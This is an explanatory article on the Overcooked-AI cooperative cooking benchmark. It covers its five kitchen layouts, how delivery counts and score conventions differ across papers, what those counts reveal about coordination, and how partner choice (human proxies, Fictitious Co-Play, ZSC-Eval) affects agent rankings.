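# Overcooked as a test of cooperation between agents, and what its delivery count measures

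## The kitchen, its rules and its score

Overcooked-AI is a small simulated kitchen in which two players cook and serve soups for a shared reward. Each player can be a person or an agent, a program that chooses its own actions. Researchers use the kitchen to study how well agents work with each other and with people, usually by counting the soups a pair delivers in a fixed time. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it, and it is still a standard test. *MARS-RA* (2026), which concerns dividing credit among cooperating agents, and *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) both use its original kitchens.

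### From video game to research environment

The kitchen is based on *Overcooked*, a video game that the two-person British studio Ghost Town Games released in 2016. Up to four players control chefs who prepare orders within a time limit, in kitchens where obstacles separate the ingredients, stoves and serving windows. Phil Duncan, a founder of the studio, told BAFTA, the British academy that gave the game two awards, that they wanted the game to be "more about teamwork and coordination" than about individual skill.

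Carroll and colleagues wanted the same quality for a scientific reason. By 2019, agents trained by playing against copies of themselves were performing impressively against human experts at Go, Dota and StarCraft. These are competitive games, where a wrong guess about the other player does less harm. In the paper's toy example, a program that plays as if its opponent were perfect picks the move that guarantees it 3 points, and gets 7 when the human opponent blunders. A wrong guess can do more harm in a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same reward. In that version of the example, the program picks the branch worth 8 points if its partner also chooses well, but the partner chooses badly and both get 1, the lowest possible score.

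Mixed teams of people and agents had also done well in Dota and a capture-the-flag game. Carroll and colleagues did not take this as proof of coordination, because the agents' individual ability might explain the advantage. They wanted a common-payoff game in which coordination was hard and deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network by trial, error and reward) worked well. No existing environment had been designed to make coordination hard, so they built one.

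### One soup, step by step

The kitchen is a grid of tiles. Each tile is floor, a counter, a pot, a dispenser or a serving point. At each time step a player takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay still, or "interact". The effect of an interaction depends on the tile the player faces and what the player is holding. A player who interacts with the onion dispenser with empty hands picks up an onion. A player who interacts with a pot while holding an onion drops it in.

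A soup takes three onions. A player fetches an onion, walks to a pot and puts it in, and one or both players repeat this until the pot holds three. The soup then cooks for 20 time steps. A player fetches a dish from the dish dispenser, scoops the soup out of the pot and carries it to the serving point. Both players then receive 20 points, whoever did the work. Besides walking and waiting, a soup made without handovers takes nine interactions: three to pick up onions, three to put them in the pot, and one each to pick up the dish, scoop the soup and serve it.

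The dispensers never run out of onions or dishes, but carrying space is limited. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021), which uses tomatoes instead of onions, specifies that each player and each counter tile can hold only one object at a time. A player with an onion has to put it somewhere before picking up a dish. Players can also pass objects across a counter, where one puts an object down and the other picks it up from the far side.

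Carroll and colleagues describe the game formally as a multi-agent Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of players, a set of actions $A_i$ for each player $i$, a transition function that gives the next state from everybody's actions, and a single reward function $R$ for all the players together. A policy $\pi$ is a player's rule for choosing actions. For two policies in an episode of $T$ time steps, the expected score is

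$$J(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(s_t)\right]=20\cdot\mathbb{E}[N],$$

where $N$ is the delivery count, the number of soups the pair serves before time runs out.

### The five layouts

A layout is a fixed kitchen map. Carroll and colleagues designed five, most of them to test either how well agents move around each other in a tight space or how well they agree on who does which job.

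Cramped Room is a single small room with one pot, where players easily bump into each other. The designers meant it to test movement. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a forgiving map where players can score high without extensive coordination.

In Asymmetric Advantages each player has a separate room, and both can reach two pots in the middle. The left-hand room has its serving point close to the pots and its ingredients far away; the right-hand room has the reverse. Either player can make a soup from start to finish, but the pair walks much less if the right-hand player fills the pots and the left-hand player serves. The layout tests whether they find this division of labour. Carroll and colleagues use it to show how a pair can fail. A human stands near a finished soup and a dish dispenser, while the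 agent faces another pot that still lacks an onion. The human is better placed to fetch the onion and the agent to make the delivery, but the human goes for a dish. An agent that assumes its partner will play optimally expects the human to turn round for the onion and keeps walking to its own dish dispenser, so both players end up fetching dishes for one soup.

Coordination Ring is a narrow loop with the ingredients, dishes and serving point in the bottom left corner and the pots in the top right. Both players can circle clockwise or both anticlockwise, and Strouse and colleagues describe the two patterns as equally successful. If the players circle in opposite directions, they block each other.

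Forced Coordination splits the kitchen in two. The left-hand player has the onions and dishes, and the right-hand player has the pots and the serving point. Every onion and dish has to cross the counter between them. The players cannot collide, so the only challenge is forming a joint plan.

Counter Circuit is a larger loop around a long central counter. A player can carry each onion around the loop to the pots, but it is faster to pass onions across the counter to a partner. Carroll and colleagues call this method non-obvious.

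The set has proved durable. *OvercookedV2* (2025), a later version that adds hidden information, still includes all five.

### Required and optional cooperation

What a delivery count can show depends heavily on whether one player could have made the soup alone. In research on automated planning, Zhang and Kambhampati (2014), in *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, call a problem $k$-agent solvable if some group of $k$ agents from the team can reach the goal without the others. A solvable problem has required cooperation if it is not 1-agent solvable, so every successful plan involves at least two agents. If one agent is enough, additional agents can only improve efficiency, for example by finishing sooner. Checking for required cooperation is computationally intractable in general, but in a kitchen this small one can see the answer at a glance.

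If the goal is one served soup, Forced Coordination is the only one of the five layouts that requires cooperation, which is optional in the other four. It resembles Zhang and Kambhampati's example of delivery trucks that cannot leave their own cities, where a package needs a truck at each end. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) use this contrast to study human-agent teams, with Forced Coordination as the required case and Counter Circuit as the optional one. They point out that one player in an optional kitchen can do the whole job while the other stands idle.

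The 2019 paper gives rough figures for what a lone player can score. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing for about 1,200 time steps and discarded very poor games, meaning those that scored roughly below what one person could achieve alone. The cut-offs were 220 points in Cramped Room, 280 in Asymmetric Advantages, 150 in Coordination Ring and 180 in Counter Circuit, or between about 7 and 14 soups. Forced Coordination had a cut-off of 160 points even though a lone player cannot serve any soup there, so the figures are better treated as a data filter than as measurements of what one player delivers when the partner does nothing.

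The difference between the two kinds of kitchen also affected training. In most layouts, agents that trained from the start with a competent simulated human never developed good skills and relied on the simulated human to earn the reward. Carroll and colleagues avoided this by first training the agents with copies of themselves. This was unnecessary in Forced Coordination, where neither partner earns anything unless both take part.

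Whether a kitchen requires cooperation also depends on the goal. Zhang and Kambhampati's analysis leaves out time, and they note that adding it can only make required cooperation more likely. One player is enough to deliver a single soup in Counter Circuit, but in any layout, delivering more soups in 400 steps than any one player could alone takes two. A high enough count therefore proves that both players worked, but not that they worked together, since each could make soups independently in a kitchen where cooperation is optional.

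### Who the partner is

The score belongs to the pair, so it means little without knowing who was in it.

In self-play, an agent trains or is tested with a copy of itself, which gives the score $J(\pi,\pi)$. In cross-play, researchers pair agents that trained separately, which gives $J(\pi_i,\pi_j)$. The self-play score minus the cross-play score is the self-play to cross-play gap. Strouse and colleagues use a simple case to explain why to expect this gap. Two agents meet head-on and must pass each other, which works equally well if each steps to its own left or each to its own right. An agent in self-play always meets a partner with its own habit, so it can settle on one side and never learn that the other is an option. The Coordination Ring kitchen poses nearly the same problem.

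Most Overcooked research aims for zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a partner the agent never met in training. Researchers ultimately want agents to work well with people.

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so researchers often substitute a human proxy, a model trained to imitate recorded human play. Carroll and colleagues made theirs by behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the action a person took in a given situation. After filtering, they had between 12 and 17 recorded games per layout. They split these into two halves and trained a model on each. They made one model available as a training partner for agents and held back the other, the proxy, for the test. The models tended to get stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that makes a model act at random after three time steps in the same position.

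The proxies are better on some layouts than on others. On the first three layouts, most of the cloned models, paired with themselves, scored about as well as an average human, but on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit they scored significantly lower. Strouse and colleagues cloned their own models from new recordings and found the same pattern. This is a problem because Forced Coordination, one of the two layouts where the proxies are weakest, is the only layout that requires cooperation.

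A weak partner also lowers the best score that any agent could reach. To allow for this, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the proxy and used its score as a "gold standard". This agent approximates a best response, the policy that scores highest with a given partner. The agents trained in self-play did badly with the proxy compared with both that standard and their own self-play scores. A study with 60 people showed the same pattern less strongly.

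### How papers report the score

Carroll and colleagues report the cumulative reward over 400 time steps, which is 20 times the delivery count. Li and colleagues do the same. Strouse and colleagues report the number of deliveries, over 540 steps when agents play with agents and over 300 steps, or one minute, when agents play with people. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) uses the same five layouts but gives a reward of 1.0 per dish and runs each game for 1,000 steps.

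A score of 10 could therefore mean half a soup or ten soups, depending on the paper. For example, Strouse and colleagues' main agent averaged 10.6 deliveries in 540 steps with a human proxy. That is 0.0196 deliveries per step, or 7.9 in 400 steps, which would be 157 points in the 2019 paper. The table gives this rate in each convention.

| Convention | Episode length | Reported as | Same rate of delivery |
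|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues, agent partners | 540 steps | deliveries | 10.6 |
| Strouse and colleagues, human partners | 300 steps | deliveries | 5.9 |
| Carroll and colleagues | 400 steps | points, 20 per soup | 157 |
| *Controllable Complementarity* | 1,000 steps | points, 1 per soup | 19.6 |

The conversion is approximate because it assumes a steady rate of delivery. An episode starts with empty pots and can end with a soup still cooking, and both lower the average rate more in a short episode. Carroll and colleagues tested their planning agents for only 100 steps, because the agents were too slow to run for longer, and multiplied the reward by four. They note that this may have introduced error.

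Multiplication cannot remove every difference between scores. The 10.6 is an average over all five layouts, while the 2019 paper reports each layout separately. The two groups also trained their proxies on different recordings, so the partners differ. Other versions change the cooking itself. The documentation of CoGrid, the framework behind the kitchen in *Controllable Complementarity*, gives an onion soup recipe that cooks for 30 steps. *VS-Bench* (2025), a test for models that take images as input, has games of 50 steps, a cooking time of 5 steps and an extra interaction to start the pot. HumanCompatibleAI's *Overcooked-AI*, the maintained software package, now allows soups with fewer than three ingredients. Scores can be compared safely when the agents played the same layout under the same rules with the same partners, which usually means within one paper.

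### Rewards that exist only in training

An untrained agent acts more or less at random and rarely completes a soup, so a reward for served soups alone gives it very little to learn from. Carroll and colleagues therefore gave their agents small extra rewards for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while a soup was cooking, and taking a soup out of the pot with a dish. They steadily reduced these rewards to zero as training went on. Strouse and colleagues gave agents 1 point for each tomato they put in the pot.

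The evaluation score counts only served soups, not these bonuses. A training curve that includes the bonuses can therefore rise while deliveries stay flat. All of the bonuses reward steps that a player can carry out alone, and none rewards leaving an onion on the counter for a partner.

### Reward as a measure of coordination

Carroll and colleagues use the cumulative reward over 400 steps as "a proxy for coordination ability" because, they argue, teammates must coordinate well to achieve high returns in this environment. Later work has repeated the premise. *Controllable Complementarity* describes the task as one where high scores require effective collaboration, and HumanCompatibleAI tells users that agents should divide up tasks as they go to earn a high reward.

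A high score identifies a well-coordinated pair only if poorly coordinated pairs cannot score high. The 2019 paper asserts this premise without testing it, and whether it holds depends on the map and on what counts as a high score. It has obvious support in Forced Coordination, where each soup needs a contribution from both players. In the other four layouts, a fast player can earn points with a useless partner, and a patient human can work around an agent that does not adapt. Biswas and colleagues dispute the premise for such kitchens, arguing that similar rewards can come from very different amounts of cooperation. Carroll and colleagues had made a similar objection about Dota, where a strong team result might owe more to the agents' individual skill than to coordination with their human teammates.

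## What the rules alone say about a delivery count

The rules of the game are enough to check part of that premise. They determine how many soups one player could make alone, how quickly a pot can produce them, and how much each player has to know about the other. Each of these limits what a delivery count can show.

### One number for two players

The team shares the 20 points for a soup, so the points don't show who fetched the onions, although the software has this information. In *GARDEN* (2026), a study of automatically designed rewards, the game's built-in training bonuses go to whichever agent filled the pot or picked up the dish, and only the delivery points go to the team.

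An evaluation that records only the team total does not show whether the partners shared the work or one did most of it. Carroll and colleagues trained an agent with a simulated human, and from one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, the agent left that partner to do most of the hard work.

A little arithmetic shows what is missing. Let $D(i,j)$ be the number of soups that players $i$ and $j$ deliver together, $D(i,0)$ the number that $i$ delivers beside an idle partner, and $D(0,j)$ the same for $j$. Player $j$'s contribution is what the team would lose if $j$ stopped working:

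$$C_j = D(i,j)-D(i,0).$$

The surplus from working together is what remains after subtracting both solo counts:

$$S = D(i,j)-D(i,0)-D(0,j).$$

The table works this through with invented numbers.

| Kitchen | $D(i,j)$ | $D(i,0)$ | $D(0,j)$ | $C_i$ | $C_j$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pots, cooperation optional | 16 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
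| One pot, cooperation optional | 13 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 4 | −4 |

In the two-pot kitchen, two players who ignored each other and stayed out of each other's way would deliver 14 soups. If a pair delivers 16, working together accounts for only 2 of them.

In Forced Coordination, both solo terms are zero, so the surplus equals the whole count, whether a clumsy pair serves 2 soups or a skilled pair serves 10. Each player's contribution also equals the whole count, because the team would deliver nothing if either player stopped. In general, the two contributions add up to $D(i,j)+S$, so they are not shares of the work.

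In the one-pot kitchen, the solo counts add up to 17, but the pot cannot cook 17 soups in the time allowed. The pair delivers 13, so its surplus is −4, even though 13 may be close to the best possible.

The decomposition is only an illustration, and the surplus does not cleanly measure cooperation even where pots are plentiful. In a narrow loop like Coordination Ring, a motionless player forces the other to go the long way round, which lowers $D(i,0)$ and inflates the surplus. An agent that has only trained with active partners may also stall beside an idle one. Its solo count is then zero in a kitchen where one player could easily cook, and the surplus reflects the agent's failure to adapt. Using scores with an untrained partner in place of $D(i,0)$ has the same drawback. Showing what the players did for each other would require a record of hand-offs.

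### How fast one pot can cook

*OvercookedV2* tested agents in the original Cramped Room, where they averaged 259 points, or 12.95 soups, when each played with a copy of itself. If a game lasted 400 steps, the pair served one soup about every 31 steps, and the soup was cooking for 20 of them. The 400-step length is an assumption, but a reasonable one, because the 2019 paper used it and it is the default both in CoGrid's *Overcooked V2*, a reimplementation of the newer kitchens, and in DI-engine, another software library that includes Overcooked.

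The rules set a limit not far above this. In Cramped Room, only one floor tile touches the pot, so only one player can use it at a time. Every soup takes at least four steps at the pot, three to add onions and one to scoop. With 20 steps of cooking, that makes 24 steps per soup and at most 16 soups in 400 steps, even if players never had to walk. Real players have to walk, and 13 is close to the most they can manage. Where soups cook for 30 steps, as in CoGrid's version of the original kitchens, the limit is 11.

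A count close to such a ceiling cannot distinguish a good partner from an adequate one. If one player brings a dish back to the pot with 15 steps to spare, and another hesitates, takes a detour and arrives just as the soup is ready, both deliver it at the same moment, because a delay that ends before the soup is done doesn't hold up the delivery. Longer delays may not change the count either, since it includes only whole soups. A pair working at this pace may have to waste as many as about 31 steps of the pot's time over the whole game before its count drops from 13 to 12.

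*OvercookedV2* reports that pairing agents that had trained separately barely changed the average score in Cramped Room, which went from 259 to 257. The paper explains this by saying that the kitchen has few high-scoring strategies, so the agents seldom surprise each other. That may be right, but the averages would look much the same if the agents did get in each other's way and lost time only while the soup was cooking anyway.

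Scores can level off below the maximum a layout allows, however. In Asymmetric Advantages, which has two pots, the same agents averaged 278 points, or about 14 soups, hardly more than a single pot yields in Cramped Room. Carroll and colleagues had found that their self-play agents used only the top pot in this layout, whereas people used both. If all the agents share a habit like that, they can score equally well with every partner and still cook far fewer soups than they could. A planner gives a better idea of the limit. On the two layouts where Carroll and colleagues were able to compute near-optimal joint plans, the planner playing with itself outscored the agents trained by self-play.

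Short games have the opposite problem, because few different scores are possible. In *VS-Bench*, even optimal agents complete only two deliveries in the 50 steps, so a delivery count can only be 0, 1 or 2. The benchmark therefore awards half of the 20 points for a soup before anyone serves it: 2 for each onion in the pot, 2 for picking up a dish and 2 for plating. It then rescales the total between the scores of random and optimal agents. This score measures progress on the recipe more finely than a delivery count, but it is no better at showing who helped whom.

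### What one cook can do alone

These counts would be easier to interpret alongside a solo baseline. The closest figures in the 2019 paper are its cut-offs for discarding poor human games, which approximate one person's solo score. The table converts these cut-offs to numbers of soups.

| Layout | Cut-off in points, about 1,200 steps | Soups | Soups per 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 220 | 11 | 3.7 |
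| Asymmetric Advantages | 280 | 14 | 4.7 |
| Coordination Ring | 150 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Forced Coordination | 160 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Counter Circuit | 180 | 9 | 3.0 |

The figures cannot be exact, because every soup is worth 20 points and no game can end on 150. Carroll and colleagues do not explain why they used 160 for Forced Coordination, where the true solo baseline is zero. They may have had in mind one person controlling both cooks, or they may have chosen a number that removed the worst games.

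The human cut-off for Cramped Room is a poor baseline for the trained pair's 259 points, because it describes a lone person, and people play much more slowly than trained agents. The cut-off comes to 73 points in 400 steps, or 109 steps per soup. The pair scores about three and a half times as much, but that ratio doesn't show how much better a pair does than a lone cook playing at the same speed.

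Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2025), in *MEAL*, offer a baseline that suits agents better. *MEAL* is a benchmark that generates random Overcooked kitchens and trains agents on one after another. Since raw counts from different kitchens are not comparable, the researchers divide each count by an estimate of what one optimal agent could deliver. They take the time for one soup to be

$$T_{\text{solo}} = 3d_{\text{onion}}+d_{\text{dish}}+d_{\text{serve}}+4+18+20,$$

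where the $d$ terms are the shortest walking distances between the pot and the onions, the dishes and the serving point. The 4 is a fixed allowance for extra movement. The 18 covers nine interactions at two steps each, one to turn and one to act, and the 20 is the cooking time. The estimate for a game of $H$ steps is $H/T_{\text{solo}}$, rounded down.

In Cramped Room the onions are one step from the pot, and the dishes and the serving point are two steps away. One soup therefore takes 49 steps, and a lone agent delivers 8 in 400 steps. By this estimate, the trained pair delivers 1.6 times as many soups as a lone agent. The human cut-off could be badly misleading as a solo baseline for a mixed team. If the agent served 8 soups while its human partner did nothing, the team would score 160 points, more than double what the cut-off implies for one person, and the agent's speed would be mistaken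 for teamwork.

The formula does not quite support Tomilin and colleagues' interpretation of a value above 1 as effective cooperation beyond what a lone agent could achieve. It overestimates a lone cook's speed by leaving out the walk back for the next onion, and underestimates it by including a wait through all 20 steps of cooking, when a sensible player would be fetching the dish. Where two pots are close together, a lone cook could fill the second while the first is cooking and might exceed 1. Two cooks working independently can also beat any solo estimate.

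Some results in *MEAL* show that the normalised count can depend little on the need to cooperate. In its smallest kitchens, where agents can often finish the task independently, one training method averaged 1.61. The same method averaged 1.59 in small kitchens generated so that no agent could complete a soup alone. We would therefore expect a score of about 1.6 in a small kitchen whether or not the agents have to rely on each other. In the largest kitchens, requiring cooperation lowered the average from 1.13 to 0.82, partly because some pairs never found a way to hand things over.

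The researchers also tried rewarding each agent only for its own actions. With a different training method, agents that shared their rewards averaged 0.90 and self-interested agents averaged 0.84, a difference within the margin of error. In some kitchens the self-interested agents found the better solution, because each had a reason to use its own onions and pot. Making the agents depend on each other lowered the average more. It fell to 0.68 when one agent could not pick up dishes and the other could not pick up onions. Neither could then cover for the other, and the agent filling the pots often had the longer job.

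The delivery count can stay steady while the agents change how they do the work. Tomilin and colleagues measured how different the two agents' actions were, from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for no overlap, and tracked this as training moved on to new kitchens. On the small kitchens, the method that had averaged 1.61 lost about 6% of its earlier delivery score by their measure of forgetting, but 28% of the difference between the agents. This is evidence that roles can become less distinct with little loss in deliveries. It is weaker evidence about cooperation, since two agents can behave differently without helping each other, and the measured difference would stay the same if they swapped roles completely.

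### What the players need to know about each other

In the original kitchens, both players see everything, including where the other player is, what each is holding, and how many onions are in each pot. The rules are also deterministic, so the same actions in the same situation always have the same result. These two facts greatly limit what can be concluded from a high score.

Determinism matters most when two agents have trained together. If a game always starts the same way and has no randomness, the players can follow an optimal joint plan with each knowing only the time step and which player it is. *OvercookedV2* takes this point from earlier work on a StarCraft benchmark. In Overcooked, two players could reach the highest possible count by each following a fixed list of 400 actions, without ever looking at each other. A pair can therefore get an excellent self-play score even if neither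 agent responds to its partner at all.

The fixed lists are useless with a new partner, but full observation helps. Each player can work out the best joint plans from the current state and carry out its own part of one. The players don't need to communicate, because both have the same information about the kitchen. *OvercookedV2* concludes that two such players fail to coordinate only if they pick plans that are immediately incompatible. The head-on meeting that Strouse and colleagues describe is such a case, but if one player moves even a step earlier, the other can see this and adjust.

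Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, turned this idea into a calculation. They treat two policies of a partner, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, as equivalent if they call for the same best responses:

$$\pi\sim\pi' \iff \mathrm{BR}(\pi)=\mathrm{BR}(\pi').$$

To play optimally, a player only needs to know which group of equivalent policies the partner's policy belongs to. If there is just one group, the player doesn't need to know anything about the partner in advance.

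They applied this to small, simplified kitchens. In one, two cooks compete for a useful central tile, and there are two groups, depending on who takes it first. In their version of Coordination Ring, the players have 11 steps to get an onion and a tomato into the same pot. There is only one group here, even though the players can go different ways round the loop and choose different pots and vegetables. Each player can watch what the other does and respond, so they don't need to agree beforehand.

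In another of their kitchens, the onion must go in exactly one step after the tomato. There are two groups when the cooks can see each other, according to who brings which vegetable, but six when the pot blocks their view, because the cooks must also agree in advance whether the tomato goes in at step 4, 5 or 6. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that knowing the partner matters in Overcooked only when both players must choose between incompatible plans at the same moment. They think such moments are rare, and suggest that this is why Strouse and colleagues could train agents without human data that played fairly well with people.

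The result for Coordination Ring comes from an 11-step game with no cooking or serving, whereas the full game is 400 steps of making soup, although the researchers report similar results for other short lengths. The calculation also covers only partners whose play is part of an equilibrium, meaning that in every situation neither player could do better by changing policy alone. This excludes a person who dawdles or forgets a finished soup. The calculation also concerns what an ideal player would have to know, not what a trained network will do. In the full-length Coordination Ring, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents keep to one direction and repeatedly collide with people until the person gave way. The agents could see the person but had not learned to respond.

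When two players block each other, both stay where they are, and the next situation is almost identical to the last. If both are deterministic, meaning that each always takes the same action in the same situation, they will block each other again, possibly until time runs out. In the 2019 planning experiments, where all the agents were deterministic, a planner that relied on an inaccurate model of its partner often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. A score near zero can therefore come from two agents that are able to carry out the whole recipe but whose actions conflict at a single step.

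## Scores with simulated partners

Two agents that trained together can score high without either responding to the other, so in most papers researchers use a harder test than self-play. They pair the trained agent with a partner it didn't train with, usually another program, and count the soups the pair delivers. The count depends on the partner's policy as well as the tested agent's.

### The 2019 comparison

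Carroll and colleagues compared four kinds of learning agent. The first trained in self-play. The second came from population-based training, in which three agents trained with each other and the researchers periodically replaced the worst with a copy of the best that had slightly different training settings. The third, the imitation agent, was a cloned model of human play. The fourth learned by reinforcement with that cloned model as its partner. Each agent then played 400-step games with the human proxy on all five layouts.

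The self-play and population-based agents scored very well with partners trained the same way, but with the proxy they struggled to match even the imitation agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher with the proxy, but fell short of the "gold standard", an agent trained directly with the proxy.

That standard helps to explain the fall from self-play scores. If $H$ is the proxy and $B$ is the gold-standard agent, the fall splits into two parts:

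$$J(\pi,\pi)-J(\pi,H)=\big[J(\pi,\pi)-J(B,H)\big]+\big[J(B,H)-J(\pi,H)\big].$$

When a self-play agent is paired with the proxy instead of a copy of itself, the drop in score has two parts. The first is the gap between the self-play pair's score and the lower score that an agent trained for the proxy gets with it, which is mostly due to the proxy's weakness. The second is the gap between that trained agent's score and the self-play agent's score with the proxy, which is what the self-play agent loses by suiting its partner badly. This second gap was large, so the proxy's weakness cannot explain the whole drop. Its size doesn't show the cause, however, because an agent can lose the same number of soups by blocking its partner, waiting at the wrong pot, or freezing in a situation it never met in training.

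The joint planner also scored far below the gold standard when it played with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues attribute much of this to the way it plans for a partner who moves optimally, but people move much more slowly.

The design of the experiment affects how far these results generalise. The cloned training partner and the proxy were trained on two halves of the same set of recorded games, and the researchers accept that the two models probably resembled each other more than either resembled a real person. This favoured the agent that trained with the clone. The population-based agents were at a disadvantage. Strouse and colleagues later trained a population of 32 agents together and found that they did significantly better than self-play agents. They suggest that the earlier population of three may have been too small to stay varied.

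The winning agent's score also included work it had left to its partner, a proxy cloned from human play. From one starting position in Asymmetric Advantages, the agent let the proxy do most of the hard work, which Carroll and colleagues attributed to training that had gone poorly there. From the other position, the two together outscored a pair of trained agents, which the researchers took as a sign that the proxy's role was hard to learn by reinforcement. The proxy was apparently filling that role better than a trained agent could, but the points still counted as evidence of the agent's ability to coordinate.

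### Fictitious Co-Play

In 2021 Strouse and colleagues showed that an agent trained without any human play could do better with a human proxy. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages. In the first, 32 agents each learn by self-play. They differ only in the random numbers that initialise their networks, but this can be enough to give them different habits, such as which side to pass on. The researchers save three copies, or checkpoints, of each agent: one before any training, one from around the time it reached half its final score, and one from the end. This produces 96 partners, ranging from useless to expert.

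In the second stage, a new agent plays with partners drawn at random from this pool. It learns a policy that approximately maximises its average score with them:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\frac{1}{96}\sum_{k=1}^{96}J(\pi,\pi_k).$$

The partners' networks no longer change, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

Strouse and colleagues tested Fictitious Co-Play with three groups of new partners: a human proxy, five untrained agents, and a varied population of 60 self-play agents covering five random initialisations, four network designs and the same three stages of training. With all three groups, it outscored self-play, the jointly trained population and an agent trained with a cloned human. Enlarging the training pool from 4 to 32 self-play agents raised the average with the human proxy from 8.4 deliveries to 10.6, but a pool of 128 raised it only to 10.8.

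The researchers also trained a version of the agent without the earlier checkpoints, so it practised only with fully trained partners. The table gives average deliveries in 540 steps. The last row is calculated from the two rows above it.

| Test partners | All checkpoints | Final checkpoints only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |
| Varied population | 11.2 | 6.9 |
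| Trained members of the varied population | 12.5 | 9.9 |

A third of the varied population had no training. If those 20 agents played like the five untrained agents in the separate test, the other 40 must have averaged 12.5 deliveries with the full method and 9.9 with the reduced one. The full method's lead is then 27% with trained partners, compared with 62% for the whole varied population, and more than half of the lead with the whole population comes from the untrained third. Practising with weak partners clearly helps an agent play with weak partners, but a reader who saw only the published average would greatly overestimate how much it helps with competent ones.

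### How much of the score needs a partner

The 8.6 deliveries with untrained partners are almost entirely the agent's own work. The same five partners produced only 1.0 delivery with the reduced version of the method, so they evidently served few soups by themselves.

The average includes Forced Coordination, where the agent cannot make a soup alone. If the pairs served nothing there, they averaged 10.75 deliveries on the other four layouts. That is equivalent to 8.0 deliveries per 400 steps, the same number that Tomilin and colleagues' formula predicts for one optimal agent in Cramped Room. The match is partly coincidence, since the other kitchens involve longer walks and some have two pots, but the rate is what we would expect from a good cook working alone.

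The pairs may have served some soups in Forced Coordination. Strouse and colleagues report that their agent beat every baseline on every layout with every group of partners. If that includes untrained partners on this layout, random behaviour must sometimes have been enough. An untrained partner on the left will now and then pick up a tomato and put it down on the shared counter, where the agent can reach it. So a soup served in a kitchen that requires cooperation means that both players contributed, but one may have contributed by accident.

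The score with untrained partners can also serve as a rough solo baseline, as long as the agent does not stall beside a useless partner. The reduced agent's 1.0 probably reflects such stalling more than an inability to cook. The full agent's 8.6 is more informative because that agent had practised with untrained partners. It made 10.6 deliveries with the human proxy, only 2.0 more, so it could have achieved about four fifths of that score with a partner that had learned nothing.

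An average of 10.6 does not show whether the agent shared the work, and the proxy did not necessarily do a fifth of it. The agent may have shared the job much more evenly when its partner was able to help. An untrained partner can also get in the way, which lowers the baseline, and the proxy was weak on two of the five layouts.

### Different test partners, different rankings

Many later methods changed the pool of training partners. Maximum entropy training rewards the pool for varied behaviour. Hidden-utility self-play gives some partners private rewards for particular actions, so one might fetch dishes often and another might avoid it. Li and colleagues' COLE expands its pool over many generations to deal with partners that work badly together. Researchers also tested their methods with different partners, which made it hard to tell which method was best.

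In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ranked five methods by their scores with several kinds of partner. The table shows the rankings for Counter Circuit, where rank 1 is the best, with a column for each kind of test partner. The last row gives each column's rank correlation with the ranking for human partners, which is 1 when the order is identical.

| Method | People | *ZSC-Eval* partners | Human proxy | Self-play agents |
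|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-utility self-play | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Maximum entropy | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| COLE | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Self-play | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Correlation with people | – | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

COLE came first with self-play agents and fourth with people, while hidden-utility self-play did the reverse. The correlation of 0.10 understates the disagreement because the self-play method came last with every kind of partner. Among the other four methods, the correlation is −0.8, so testing only with self-play agents would have ranked them in nearly the opposite order from testing with people.

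The choice of partner mattered less in Coordination Ring, where the human proxy and the *ZSC-Eval* partners gave the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.90, and self-play agents reached 0.70. The evidence that the *ZSC-Eval* partners are better than a human proxy therefore comes from a single layout and five methods. With so few methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes the correlation by 0.1.

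Each of the older kinds of partner has a known weakness. *ZSC-Eval* shows that new self-play agents behave much like those in the training pools of methods such as Fictitious Co-Play, even though they started from different random seeds. An agent trained with one of these methods has therefore already practised with very similar partners. When researchers test methods by pairing their finished agents with each other, an agent may even meet members of its own training pool. Human proxies avoid that overlap, but they need recorded games and don't capture the variety of human play.

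### Best-Response Proximity

Wang and colleagues try to solve this by building test partners with deliberately different preferences. A partner receives the ordinary game reward plus a bonus or penalty for certain events:

$$r_w(s,a)=r(s,a)+\phi(s,a)\cdot w.$$

Here $\phi$ records which events have just happened, such as picking up a dish or putting an ingredient in a pot, and $w$ sets how much the partner likes or dislikes each one. At most three events can have nonzero weights. The partner trains alongside a second agent that receives only the game reward. The second agent learns an approximate best response to the partner, so each candidate partner comes with an example of how to play well with it.

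The researchers generate up to 194 candidate partners per layout and discard any that cannot complete a delivery even with their best response. They then look for a subset whose best responses differ as much as possible, because partners that behave differently can still have the same best response. For each best response $i$, a vector $\theta_i$ lists how often each event occurs in its games. The diversity of a subset is the determinant of the matrix with entries $K_{ij}=\theta_i\cdot\theta_j$, which is large when the vectors point in very different directions and zero when one is a linear combination of the others. The researchers add half-trained versions of the chosen partners, for a total of 20 or 30 partners depending on the layout.

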